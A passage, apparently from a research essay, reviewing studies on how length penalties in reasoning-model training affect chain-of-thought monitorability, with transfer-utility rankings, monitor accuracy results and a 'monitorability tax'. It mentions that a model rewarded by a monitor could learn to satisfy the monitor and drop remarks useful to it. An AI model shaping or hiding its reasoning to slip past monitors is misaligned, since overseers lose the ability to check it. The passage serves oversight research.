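| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
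| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate and most efficient models write the least useful reasoning for weaker ones. The evidence is stronger for efficiency than for accuracy. They report that transfer utility has a correlation of +0.68 with length and −0.39 with accuracy. When only the overall rankings of the 12 models are compared, the correlations are about +0.80 for length and −0.17 for accuracy. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are accurate, and their reasoning is long and useful to weaker models.

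Transfer utility also predicted how well weak monitors could check mathematics. When a monitor flagged a chain of thought as wrong, the flag was more often correct if the chain came from a model with high transfer utility. In the test with planted errors, this held even after adjusting for length. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared after the same adjustment, probably because the monitors lacked the necessary knowledge.

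Adding a standard quality score to the reward may not correct this. Roytburg and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the step-level reward model that Ye and colleagues mainly used, and found almost no correlation between its scores and transfer utility. A reward for legibility would need to measure something else, such as how well a weaker model can continue the solution.

These results compare models that differ in many ways besides length, so they don't show that adding a length term would make a given model harder to monitor. Training experiments are more encouraging. Xiong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with three different limits on response length. The average monitorability score was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192. The tighter limits slightly lowered performance. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always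 Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing a hard limit, L1-Exact's target length and Kimi's group-relative length penalty.

The findings are easier to reconcile if tightening a length limit removes repetition first and useful explanation later. A moderate limit could then make reasoning easier to follow, but tightening it further would remove steps that a monitor needs. Nobody has found the point at which the harm outweighs the benefit, and it probably varies with the difficulty of the problem.

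A length term also puts far less pressure on any particular statement than a content penalty does. In the earlier group of four correct rollouts, with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, the standard deviation is about 1,870 tokens, so a 30-token sentence that mentions a shortcut lowers a rollout's advantage by only about 0.016. If the four rollouts otherwise tied and a monitor penalised that sentence, that rollout's advantage would be −1.73. But the length term still rewards dropping any text that doesn't help earn the reward, and over a long training run this could include remarks that would be useful to a monitor.

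A developer who wants short but monitorable reasoning should therefore start with a loose length limit and tighten it gradually, measuring monitorability at each stage on problems of varying difficulty. The developer should keep this measurement out of the reward so that the model doesn't learn to satisfy the monitor.

If the length term is meant to save computing power, the choice of model matters too. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons more could match a larger one that reasons little and be easier to monitor. The smaller model needed more computing power to do this, and OpenAI calls the extra computing power a "monitorability tax".
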